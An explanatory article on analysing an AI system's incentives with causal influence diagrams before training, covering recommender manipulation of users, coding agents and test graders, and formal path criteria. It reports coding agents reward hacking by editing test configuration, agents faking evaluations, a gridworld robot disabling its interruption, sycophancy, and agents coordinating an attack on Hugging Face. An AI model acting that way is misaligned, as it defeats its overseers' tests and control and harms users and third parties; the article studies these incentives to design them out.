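# Analysing an AI system's incentives before training when its environment is open-ended

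## What is incentive analysis before training, and what makes an environment open-ended?

Incentive analysis uses an AI system's objective and a model of its environment to work out which parts of that environment the system would gain reward by influencing or learning about. For example, suppose a system recommends posts on a social network and earns reward when users click. Showing users what they already like will raise its reward. Changing what they like may also raise it, for instance by showing them posts that stir strong emotions and make their clicks easier to predict. An analyst can identify this second route from the design, before the recommender is trained.

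The example comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021) by Everitt, Carey and colleagues. Their main tool was the influence diagram, a chart of a choice and its consequences that decision analysts had long used to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues used it to predict what a machine-learning system would do if training made it good at its objective. The paper's worked examples have a handful of variables each. But many AI agents now work with a command line, a web browser, human users and other agents, so no designer can list everything such an agent might affect.

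### A coding agent and its reward

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to fix software bugs. The model receives a description of a bug, a copy of the project's code and a shell, which is a text interface for reading and editing files and running programs. When the model finishes, a set of tests checks the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off container with no internet connection.

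The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets observations from, which here means the files, the shell, the test programs and whatever else it can reach. A rollout is one complete attempt, from bug report to test result. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next command from what it has seen so far. The training software adjusts the policy by running many rollouts, comparing their rewards and changing the model so that the choices made in higher-reward rollouts become more likely. The objective is the quantity that this process pushes up, in this case the average reward over many bugs.

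In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon does this in production. When the agent stops, the software extracts the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. It also discards any changes to test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used such a file to bypass the tests. That agent earned its reward without fixing anything, which researchers call reward hacking. The developer wanted a repaired program but rewarded the agent for passing tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another training system for coding agents, points out that tests give a trustworthy reward only when passing them corresponds to having done the task.

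### Incentives, intentions and behaviour

An incentive exists when some change in the environment would raise the reward, so it depends on both the objective and the environment. If the agent can edit the tests and the edited tests count, there is an incentive to edit them, even if no agent ever does. An intention belongs to a particular system, such as one that edits the tests in order to pass. Behaviour is what a system does in its rollouts.

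An incentive, a behaviour and an intention can each be present without the others. A policy may have an incentive to use a trick but never discover it. An agent may also wreck a test file by accident. Some effects have no incentive behind them: if every good policy for fixing bugs happens to fill the disk with log files, and the log files don't affect the reward, then the full disk is a side effect under Everitt and colleagues' definition. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that removes certain incentives, but they note that removing an incentive does not guarantee that the behaviour goes away. A model whose developers have given it a "character" might pursue a reward hack that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

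Incentives are one of several influences on a system's behaviour. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an introduction to the subject for the Causal Incentives Working Group, also list limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface to the environment. Incentives are worth studying because an analyst can work them out without understanding the inside of the system, and nobody fully understands the inside of a large neural network.

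### Why do it before training?

"Before training" here means before anyone starts a training run on the objective and environment in question. This is different from "pretraining", the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. In *Avalon-M1*, for example, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing base model on 38,374 examples before starting 200 steps of reinforcement learning. An incentive analysis of that last stage would come before training in this sense, but well after pretraining. The model would already have habits of its own, though the new reward would not yet have shaped it.

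Problems are cheaper to fix before training. Changing a reward rule or a file permission on paper takes minutes, while changing it after the run means paying for another run, and someone may first have to discover that something went wrong. Analysing the design also doesn't rely on the finished system behaving well under test. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, worried that a capable agent could learn to "fake" its way through tests and then act differently once in use, much as some diesel cars ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. Working before training also avoids the risk that the system does damage while people study it.

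The analysis also answers a different question from a test of a finished model. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes auditing a model from evaluating a training procedure, with fairness as the example. An auditor asks whether a particular hiring model treats applicants unfairly, while someone evaluating the procedure asks whether every model that did the training task as well as possible would have to be unfair. If so, retraining with the same objective and data will not help.

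Some alternatives to incentive analysis can also be used before a training run begins. *SimHack* (2026) predicts the training step at which at least half of an agent's rollouts will show reward hacking, but it needs data from a small number of earlier runs in the same environment. Analysing the design requires no earlier runs, though it does require a correct account of the environment, which may be harder to get. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments for flaws before launch and still wrote that "the real test came during training".

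### The causal influence diagram

Analysts usually describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables causally affect others. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent the reward, and structure nodes represent everything else in the model. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the agent can observe that variable before it chooses.

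For the recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, another from posts to the user's opinions, and a third from opinions to clicks. Because opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, the system may have an instrumental control incentive on them, meaning an incentive to influence them because doing so changes the utility. The precise criterion and the proof that it is correct require more formal detail, but the basic method is to look for such paths.

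The same analysis applies to the coding agent. The developer intends the agent's commands to affect reward through the project's code, which affects whether the tests pass. If the agent can also edit the test files that the grader uses, its commands can affect reward through those files too. A grader can block this second route by restoring the official tests before running them, as Amazon's does. This analysis is easy once someone has thought to include the test files as a node in the diagram.

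### From a grid to the internet

It is feasible to think of every node in a gridworld, a small board like a chessboard on which an agent moves one square at a time. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues measure at most ten squares by ten and allow four moves: left, right, up and down. In one of them, the agent is a warehouse robot that earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. Its path crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption freezes it until the episode ends. The robot can disable the interruption by pressing a button elsewhere on the board, but this makes its walk longer. The designers want the robot to leave the button alone. A reader who knows the rules can see that pressing it earns more points on average, and can be sure of having missed nothing, because the program that runs the board contains every object and every rule.

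Researchers still use these boards for that reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts language models into text versions of them. The prompts leave out the objectives and the reward rules, so the models have to explore.

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini in a more open-ended setting. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. The agents share files and a message board, can read one another's working notes, and in many tasks have a shell and web search tools. One rollout can last more than five hours, and the training run used 147 different environments. The agents have administrator rights in the shell, so they can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, including the tools that build their programs and the inputs the grader will use to judge them. If the system also had human users, as a commercial assistant would, the list of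 things the agents could affect would have no obvious end. Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments in small artificial settings partly because multi-step reward hacking appears in realistic settings in "complex and hard-to-predict ways".

An environment is open-ended when its designer cannot list all of its relevant variables and causal links. This can happen for four reasons, which require different remedies.

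Sometimes there are too many variables. In principle, every file in a sandbox is a variable, and so is every page on the web. A designer may understand what a file is and what the agent can do to it, and still be unable to give each file its own node. Grouping variables helps, but it loses detail.

Other variables already exist in the environment, but the designer doesn't know about them. Yan and colleagues took the 500 reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, and graded them under different conditions. The verdicts on 15 of them changed with the conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound network access. Network access was therefore affecting the reward for unchanged code. A designer who drew arrows only from the code to the test result would have left this variable out, and might not have found it without running the tests.

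People and other agents raise a different problem because they respond to the system. The designer of a recommender knows that users have opinions and can draw a node for them, but cannot easily specify how those opinions will shift after months of recommendations, or how users will behave once they suspect that the system is steering them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe an adversary who acts more cautiously on learning that the agent has gained access to more information. A model fitted to the adversary's earlier behaviour would then be wrong.

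Finally, agents can create variables that did not exist when the designer drew the diagram. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, put the number of agents involved at about 1,200, each in a separate sandbox. Through the board, one agent's posts could change what another agent did. A search of the environment beforehand might have found the means of building the board, but the board itself did not exist yet. Everitt and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that such diagrams have difficulty expressing causal relationships that change as events unfold.

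### Two things "tractable" can mean

Whether incentive analysis is tractable in such an environment depends on whether one means building the diagram or doing the calculation once the diagram exists.

Drawing the right causal diagram is harder than calculating incentives from it. The method in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) requires only the diagram's arrows, not estimates of how strong the effects are. The paper suggests that an analyst who is unsure of the arrows can repeat the analysis for several candidate diagrams, but it also briefly lists the need to know the diagram as a limitation. The 2021 paper partly addresses this by pointing out that many causal relationships follow directly from the designer's own choices. This is convincing for a sandbox whose permissions the developer wrote, but much less so for what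 a user will believe after a year of conversation.

With open-ended environments, the hard part is mostly writing down the model. Go is the reverse case. Its rules are short and its reward is exact, so anyone can write down a complete model of the game, but working out the best play is hard. Farquhar and colleagues recall a move by the program AlphaGo that baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder.

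Even when the environment is too open-ended to list its variables, a developer can draw a coarse diagram of it and sometimes learn something. The 2019 paper analyses a question-answering system using a diagram in which a single node, "world state", stands for everything outside the machine. The system earns reward when its answers turn out right, and people act on those answers, so it has an incentive to influence the world. For example, if a respected system predicts a company's bankruptcy, the prediction may frighten off investors and bring the bankruptcy about. A similar diagram of the coding agent, with one node for "the sandbox", would correctly show an incentive to influence the sandbox, but influencing the sandbox is the agent's job. A useful diagram has to be detailed enough to separate the ways of earning reward that the developer wants from those the developer doesn't, and at that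 level of detail things get left out.

When the diagram behind an incentive analysis is bound to be incomplete, a developer can safely conclude less from the analysis. Finding one bad incentive is still useful, even if others stay hidden, because the developer can remove it. Concluding that there is *no* incentive to tamper with the tests or manipulate users requires a much more complete diagram. A developer would most like to put this conclusion in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

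## What does the formal analysis prove, and what must the designer already know?

A theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 justifies looking for paths in a diagram. If no path runs from the decision through a variable to the reward, the agent cannot gain reward by influencing that variable, however strong or weak the other effects in the diagram are. If a path exists, an incentive is possible but not certain. Both results apply to the real environment only as far as the diagram is accurate.

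### From a diagram to a model

A causal influence diagram shows which variables affect which others, but not how. To define an incentive exactly, Everitt and colleagues needed the "how" as well. They put it into a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"), a construction that A. P. Dawid had proposed in 2002. It has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram
- a background variable for each node, standing for whatever affects that node but does not appear in the diagram, such as a user's mood that morning
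- a function for each node except the decision, which computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its background variable
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which must be independent of one another

Because of the independence condition, anything that affects two nodes needs its own node. For example, a news story needs a node if it changes both a user's opinions and how often they click.

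The decision node has no function until someone chooses a policy. The policy takes what the agent observes, and perhaps a random number, and returns a decision. Every node then has a function, and an analyst can run the model by drawing values for the background variables and computing each node in turn. A policy is optimal if it gives the highest average total for the utility nodes.

The analyst can also use the model to work out what would have happened otherwise. To find the effect of setting a node to some value, the analyst replaces the node's function with that value and recomputes the other nodes, keeping the background variables the same. If $O$ stands for a user's opinions and $d$ for a particular set of posts, then $O_d$ stands for the opinions the user would hold after seeing $d$.

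### What counts as an incentive

A recommender's posts affect clicks directly, because users like some posts more than others, and indirectly, by changing users' opinions. To isolate the indirect effect, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual, $U_{O_d}$, which is the number of clicks the user would give the posts they actually saw if they held the opinions that a different set of posts, $d$, would have given them. Nobody could observe this number for a real user, because it combines posts from one history with opinions from another, but the model's functions determine it.

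The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares this number with the ordinary one. Let $z$ be what the agent has observed. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid z] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid z],$$

where $U$ is the total utility and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average when the agent follows that policy. The 2021 definition leaves $d$ open. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of the work, require the inequality to hold for at least one alternative decision $d$. In words, the incentive exists if the agent's average reward would have been different had $X$ responded to some other decision while everything else responded to the actual one.

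Some invented numbers may help. Suppose that political posts make users angry and apolitical posts leave them calm, and that users click on this many posts in every hundred:

| Posts shown | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 4 | 5 |
| Political | 3 | 6 |

Apolitical posts earn 4 clicks because the user stays calm, and political posts earn 6 because the user becomes angry. The optimal policy therefore shows political posts. If the user saw the political posts but had the opinions of someone who had seen apolitical ones, they would click only 3 times. Because the number of clicks would change from 6 to 3, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

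If the 3 were a 6, political posts would still be optimal and would still make users angry, but calm users would have clicked on them just as often. There would be no instrumental control incentive, and the anger would be a side effect. The diagram is the same in both cases because opinions still affect clicks on apolitical posts, so a designer can't distinguish the cases from the arrows alone.

The inequality can also go the other way. If calm users clicked on 8 political posts, making users angry would reduce the recommender's clicks, but under the definition it would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The incentive therefore means that the agent's effect on opinions matters to its reward, not that the agent gains from making people angry.

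### The path criterion

Calculating these averages requires all the functions in the model. Theorem 18 of the 2021 paper instead gives a test that uses only the arrows. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one SCIM with those arrows has it.

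The criterion is sound, meaning that it never wrongly rules out an incentive, and the proof is short. If there is no such path, then either the decision does not lead to $X$ or $X$ does not lead to any utility node. In the first case, changing the decision would not change $X$. In the second, $X$ might change, but no utility would change as a result. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

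The argument doesn't depend on the policy being optimal. Even an agent with a poor policy gets no reward through $X$ if the path is missing, though it may still disturb $X$ by accident.

The criterion is also complete. For any diagram that has a path through $X$, Everitt and colleagues construct a model with the incentive. Every variable takes the value 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the node before it, and everything else stays at 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the optimal decision is 1. If $X$ had instead taken the value it takes when the decision is 0, the reward would have been 0, so there is an incentive on $X$.

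The test is "complete" in the sense that no other test using only the diagram's arrows could rule out more incentives. If the test does not rule out an incentive, the developer's own system may still lack it, because incentives depend on the system's functions as well as the arrows. Completeness also does not guarantee that the diagram includes everything in the environment.

In the example above, only an exact tie between 6 and 6 left the path without a real incentive, and such ties would be rare if someone picked the numbers at random. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues suspected that, in general, paths lack a real incentive only in such rare cases. They pointed to a 1995 result by Christopher Meek, which shows that variables connected by the arrows in an ordinary causal graph are statistically dependent for almost every choice of probabilities. Nobody had proved the equivalent for incentives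 when Carey (2024) reviewed the question in his Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*.

An incentive that is almost always present may still be tiny. The criterion treats a path that yields one extra click a year the same as one that yields a million, and both the 2021 paper and Carey's thesis list this as a limitation. A developer with a long list of flagged variables needs another way to decide which ones to worry about.

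### Changing the recommender's reward

In the recommender's diagram, the criterion flags the user's later opinions, which the posts affect, but not the original opinions, because the recommender can't change what a user thought before seeing any posts.

The recommender would still earn more if it could choose the original opinions. Decision analysts say that a variable like this has value of control, meaning that the agent could do better by setting it, even if it has no way to do so. Carey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess program, which would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to changes in it, as a safe system should respond to its shutdown button. Value of control is a useful second check when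 the analyst doubts the diagram, because it also identifies variables that the agent would gain from influencing if it found a route the analyst had missed.

To remove the system's incentive to influence users' later opinions, a designer has to break the path from posts through opinions to reward. The system can hardly avoid showing posts that affect what people think, so Everitt and colleagues break the link between opinions and reward. They propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, which come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it should still choose posts that the user would like.

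The prediction has to be about the original user. A model trained on ordinary click records would learn from people who had already scrolled through many posts, and might treat the effect of those posts as part of their taste. The 2021 paper suggests predicting the clicks each post would get if it were the only post the system offered. The 2020 version suggests collecting the training data by showing each person only one post. If the developer later retrains the predictor on users whom the recommender has influenced, their changed opinions affect the reward again, through the predictor.

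Carey describes the ideal reward slightly differently, as the clicks a user would give if they had seen only posts that left their preferences unchanged. No experiment can measure this directly for a user who has seen the recommendations, so the redesign is much harder to build than to draw. He cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues that infers these clicks from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, but this requires further assumptions about how preferences change.

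Rewarding predicted clicks also doesn't prevent side effects. If a user already likes clicking on inflammatory posts, the redesigned system will show them, and the user's opinions may shift as they did before. Carey covers such cases with the impact incentive, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable further than some threshold from where a baseline policy would have left it. A diagram admits an impact incentive if the decision leads to both the variable and some utility node, even along different paths. This condition is broader than the one for instrumental control incentives, so the redesigned recommender's diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions but still admits an impact incentive. A designer who wants to keep users' opinions from drifting for any reason, rather than just stop the system from gaining by changing them, needs something stronger than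 the new reward.

### What the analyst has to know

The analysis of the recommender assumed that the diagram is known, that its structure stays fixed, that there is a single decision, and that the agent follows an optimal policy. Knowing the diagram is the most demanding of these requirements for a designer.

The analyst mostly needs to know which variables don't directly affect which others, because leaving out an arrow rules out a direct effect. Drawing an arrow means only that one variable *may* affect another directly, since a function in a SCIM may ignore some of its inputs. An unnecessary arrow can suggest an incentive that isn't there, while wrongly omitting one can hide a real incentive. The analyst can therefore draw every arrow they can't rule out, as long as the arrows don't form a loop. If there is still no path through $X$, there is no instrumental control incentive on $X$, and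 there is also none in any diagram made by removing some of those arrows.

Everitt and colleagues derive many of the arrows from the designer's own choices, and the 2019 paper suggests checking several candidate diagrams when the arrows are uncertain. Design choices help most when they block a link, for example by having a grader use a fresh copy of the tests. Checking candidates works if one of them is correct or includes all the real arrows. In an open-ended environment, though, an analyst who draws every arrow they can't rule out may draw nearly all of them, and the criterion will then flag nearly everything.

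More rollout data won't necessarily show which diagram is right. In an example from an appendix to the 2021 paper, the agent sets $D$ to 0 or 1 and a variable $X$ copies it. The reward could be $X + D$ or $2D$. The data look the same under both rules whatever policy the agent follows, but only the first rule gives an instrumental control incentive on $X$. To find out which rule applies, someone has to read the reward code or change $X$ separately from $D$.

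The analyst also has to decide what to count as the agent. Carey gives the example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a Q-learner, a reinforcement learning system that estimates the future reward from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst draws the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, there is an instrumental control incentive on the future state of the environment. If the analyst draws only the part that picks the highest estimate, and treats the estimate as its utility, the incentive disappears, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. Yet the machine is the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the future may be just as finely tuned to its reward. *Discovering Agents*, a paper listed by the research group Causal Incentives, offers a causal test for locating the agents in a system. Carey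 thinks that approaches of this kind still depend too much on how the modeller sorts the variables.

The fixed-structure premise is a problem when one event changes what can affect what. Suppose a coding agent can alter its grade only after finding a password. A diagram can include an arrow from the agent's later commands to the grader, but it can't easily show that the arrow matters only in rollouts where the agent found the password. Decision trees can represent this, but they need a separate branch for every sequence of events. Everitt and colleagues (2019) and Carey (2024) both left a theory of incentives for such trees to future work.

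As for optimal policies, the 2019 paper calls perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic" but defends it as the limit that more intelligent systems approach. Experiments would have to show whether trained systems get close enough to that limit for the analysis to predict their behaviour. The same paper notes that incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on what is true. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a mathematical example of an agent that can either be honest or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). When the agent's beliefs rest on a wrong model of its situation, making honesty more rewarding than sycophancy does not ensure that it behaves safely. A designer who relied on a correct diagram of the environment would miss this problem, because the error is in the agent's model of the environment.

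### Agents that make many decisions

The theorem covers a single decision, while a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands. The designer can treat the choice of the whole policy as the decision. The criterion then applies, but it can't show whether the agent has an incentive at its first command or only at its last.

Carey extends the analysis to individual decisions. This is difficult because an incentive at one step can depend on what the agent does at the others. He imagines a lock with the combination 9-9, whose digits the agent chooses one at a time. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever comes next. He therefore defines four versions of a multi-decision incentive, depending on whether it must be present for all policies, some policy, all optimal policies or some optimal policy.

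One test can rule out all four kinds of incentive. The analyst picks a decision, treats every other decision as an ordinary node in the environment, and looks for a path as before. If there is no path, there is no incentive of any kind among the four. Treating the other decisions this way is safe because any policy the agent might follow there is a function that an ordinary node could have.

Farquhar and colleagues use the same step-by-step analysis to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, their method for removing some incentives. At each action, an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from that point to the end of the task. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval of that action. The proof consists of finding the paths in each diagram. Like the proof for the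 recommender, it depends on the arrows being correct, and a real task might contain links between steps that the diagram leaves out.

Value of information is harder to extend to several decisions, because an agent may forget what it saw earlier. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved the first complete criterion for several decisions. It covers "soluble" diagrams, in which, roughly, the agent remembers the earlier observations that still matter. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) made partial progress on agents that forget such observations, but finding a complete criterion remained an open problem. A language-model agent that loses its early notes during a long task may well be one of these forgetful agents.

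### Can anything else supply the diagram?

PyCID, a Python library from Causal Incentives, can search a diagram for the paths once someone has entered it. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates part of the drawing. Its algorithm creates a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, then adds arrows to that node from the variable and the variables it directly affects. But the algorithm starts from a causal graph of the environment, so someone must already have worked out what affects what. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which uses causal influence diagrams to study how to get a model to report the information it has, also takes the graph as part of the problem's definition.

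Another approach is to learn about an AI system by observing its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an observer can infer from this about the system's choices in new environments. The designer doesn't need to know those choices in advance, but the analysis assumes that a well-specified causal model describes how the system represents the world. It also requires observed behaviour, and a system not yet trained on the new objective hasn't produced any.

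The agent itself might eventually learn the diagram. Richens and Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent which achieves its goals across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Perhaps a developer could then extract that structure and use it to find the agent's incentives. Carey doubts that this is practical at present, because real systems don't cope with every possible change and what they have learned may be scattered across millions of weights. A simpler problem for analysis before training is that the agent would not have learned the diagram yet.

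## What happens to the conclusions when a variable or an arrow is missing?

The path criterion rules out an incentive to control a variable only if no path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. If the designer left out a variable or an arrow, the real environment may contain such a path even though the diagram doesn't. A finding that an incentive is possible needs only one path, so it still holds in an incomplete diagram as long as every arrow drawn is real.

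### Leaving out a node or an arrow

Suppose a recommender can show one of two posts. If users' moods stayed the same, a user would click on a gardening post with probability 0.50 and on a political post with probability 0.45. But the political post also makes users restless, and restless users click more, which raises its click probability by 0.10. The gardening post does not affect their mood. With the effect of mood included, the click probabilities are 0.50 for the gardening post and 0.55 for the political post. If training makes the recommender good at earning clicks, it will therefore show the political post.

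The complete diagram has arrows from posts to mood, from mood to clicks and from posts directly to clicks. The system has an instrumental control incentive on mood, because the political post would earn only 0.45 if it left users in the same mood as the gardening post does.

Now suppose the designer never thinks of mood, but measures click rates on real users and draws a single arrow from posts to clicks. The measurements include the effect of mood, so the arrow does too. The designer correctly predicts that the system will show the political post, and correctly finds an incentive to control clicks. But the designer can't tell from the analysis whether the system has an incentive to control mood, because mood isn't in the diagram.

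Leaving out an arrow is worse than leaving out a variable. Suppose the designer includes users' mood because users have complained about it, but believes that it doesn't affect clicks. Without an arrow from mood to clicks, the criterion wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence mood. If the designer estimated click rates by asking people in a neutral mood to rate each post, the prediction of what the system will choose is also wrong.

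| Diagram | Gardening post | Political post | Predicted choice | Verdict on mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.50 | 0.55 | Political | Incentive |
| No mood node, total effect kept | 0.50 | 0.55 | Political | None given |
| No arrow from mood to clicks, rates from neutral raters | 0.50 | 0.45 | Gardening | Wrongly cleared |
| No arrow from mood to clicks, rates from real users | 0.50 | 0.55 | Political | Wrongly cleared |

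The error in the last row is the hardest to catch. The model fits the click data and predicts the right post but is still wrong about mood, so watching the trained system choose posts wouldn't expose the mistake.

### Removing a node without losing its effects

Leaving out a node keeps the verdicts on other nodes correct only if the designer preserves its effects in the diagram. Suppose that mood affects clicks by changing how long users stay on the site, so the path runs from posts to mood to session length to clicks. If the designer erases mood and its arrows, no path leads from posts to session length, and the criterion wrongly rules out an incentive to influence session length. Adding an arrow from posts to session length corrects the error.

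Researchers who study causal graphs call the correct procedure latent projection. *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) traces it to work by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl in 1990. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) states it as two rules for the variables that remain:

- Draw an arrow from one variable to another if the full graph has a directed path between them whose intermediate nodes are all hidden. A direct arrow counts as such a path.
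- Draw a two-headed arrow between two variables if a hidden common cause affects both of them through hidden nodes only.

Latent projection produces the same graph regardless of the order in which the analyst removes the hidden variables. It also preserves ancestry, as *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs* (2018) points out, so one remaining variable leads to another in the smaller graph exactly when it did in the full one. The path criterion depends only on which variables lead to which, so its result for each remaining variable is the same in both graphs.

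Like the paths, the incentives stay the same. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) proves that an analyst can remove variables from a structural causal model without changing any counterfactual about the remaining ones, provided that the removed part gives a unique output for every input. Models without loops meet this condition because each variable follows from the ones before it. The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares counterfactuals, so it gives the same result before and after the removal.

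These results mean that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim when the diagram omits some variables than when it is complete. The lack of an arrow from posts to session length then means that posts have no direct effect on session length and also no effect through anything the designer left out. For an open-ended environment, the designer has to make this claim about variables that nobody has listed.

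Latent projection also assumes that the designer keeps the decision and the reward in the model. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities. If the real utility is missing from the list of variables, the procedure labels the variables that feed into it as utilities instead, so the agent can appear to want something different. If a decision is missing, the procedure labels the variables that the decision affects as decisions.

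### Drawing too many arrows

For instrumental control incentives, a designer in doubt can safely draw the arrow, because an extra arrow may create paths but never removes one.

Including every arrow that the designer can't rule out causes false alarms. Suppose that ten variables come after the decision and before the reward, in a known order, and that the designer can't rule out any direct effect of an earlier item on a later one. The diagram then has 66 arrows among its twelve nodes, and the criterion flags all ten variables. It would flag them for any system with ten such variables, so the designer has learned nothing about this one. Only variables that come before the decision go unflagged.

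A designer needs a lot of knowledge to clear even one variable from such a diagram. To clear the fifth of the ten, the designer must break every route from the decision to it or every route from it to the reward. The decision can reach it directly or through any of the four earlier variables. These five routes share no arrows, so breaking them all requires ruling out at least five effects. Six separate routes lead from the variable to the reward, so breaking those requires ruling out at least six. If the designer can rule out only four effects, the verdict stays the same.

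A single design choice, such as running the grader on a machine that the agent can't reach, can sometimes rule out all of these effects.

### When an extra arrow hides an incentive

Drawing extra arrows isn't safe for response incentives, which exist when every optimal policy responds to changes in a variable. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues gave the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the system can't observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker.

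Suppose that active and inactive days are equally common, that sensor noise makes the tracker misidentify them 10% of the time, and that the system scores 1 for a suitable recommendation and 0 for an unsuitable one. The best policy follows the tracker and scores 0.9 on average. When noise changes the tracker's reading, it also changes the recommendation, so there is a response incentive on the noise.

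If we now add an arrow from physical activity to the decision, the system can observe activity directly. It can then score 1 every time while ignoring the tracker, so the response incentive on the noise disappears. The criterion that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 gives the same result. Under this criterion, a variable can have a response incentive only if a path from it to the decision remains after we delete the arrow to the decision from any observation that can't improve the choice, given everything else the system observes. The new arrow makes the step count redundant, and deleting the step count's arrow breaks the path from the noise.

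A missing observation can mislead a designer who wants the agent to have a response incentive. Suppose an agent earns reward for stopping when its operator wants it to stop, and the shutdown button is the only sign of the operator's wishes in the diagram. The criterion then allows an incentive to respond to the button. But if the real agent can also read messages that fully reveal those wishes, an optimal policy can ignore the button, and the designer would miss this because the diagram omits the messages.

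A missing observation can't hide an instrumental control incentive when there is only one decision, because the relevant paths lead away from that decision. It can when there are several decisions, because a path from an earlier decision can pass through what a later one observes. For example, if a coding agent reads a note that it wrote earlier, a path runs from the earlier command through the note to the later command, and from there to the reward.

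### Hidden causes and unknown probabilities

A designer may also miss a variable that the agent can't influence but that affects two others. Everitt and colleagues' fitness example includes an estimate of walking distance, which the app computes from the step count. The estimate is useless to a system that already observes the step count. But suppose the app adjusts the estimate for the user's age, and age also affects how many calories the user needs. The estimate then carries information about age, so observing it can improve the recommendation. A designer using a diagram without age would wrongly rule out value of information and a response incentive for the estimate. They could also wrongly rule out value of control, since that test uses the same rule for deleting redundant observations.

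If the analysis finds no instrumental control incentive, that conclusion still holds when the diagram omits a common cause of two variables. The omission violates the requirement that background variables be independent, but the proof that the path criterion is sound holds for every combination of background values, whether or not the variables are correlated. In the example, the recommendation has no effect on the user's age, so leaving out age doesn't hide any path from the recommendation to the reward.

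Handling a hidden cause carelessly can lead an analyst to find an incentive that doesn't exist. Suppose that mood affects both clicks and how many messages users send, and that messages have no effect on clicks. Someone who knows only that messages and clicks rise together might draw an arrow from messages to clicks, and the diagram would then wrongly imply an incentive to control messages. The two-headed arrow of latent projection records the correlation without creating a directed path. In *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, Evans (2014) showed that no ordinary graph can capture everything hidden variables do to the data, however many kinds of arrow it uses, and introduced edges that join three or more variables. The test for directed paths doesn't need this extra detail.

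Sometimes the designer knows the variables but not the strength of their effects. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues handled this by adding an unobserved parameter node, usually written $\Theta$, whose value determines the unknown relationship. The designer specifies a probability for each possible value and draws no arrow from $\Theta$ to the decision. For the two posts, $\Theta$ could be the amount that restlessness adds to the click rate. If the designer thinks it is 0.10 with probability 0.6 and zero otherwise, the political post's expected click rate is

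$$0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.51.$$

The political post's click rate exceeds 0.50, so the optimal policy shows that post. The rate would fall to 0.45 if the post didn't affect mood, so there is an instrumental control incentive on mood.

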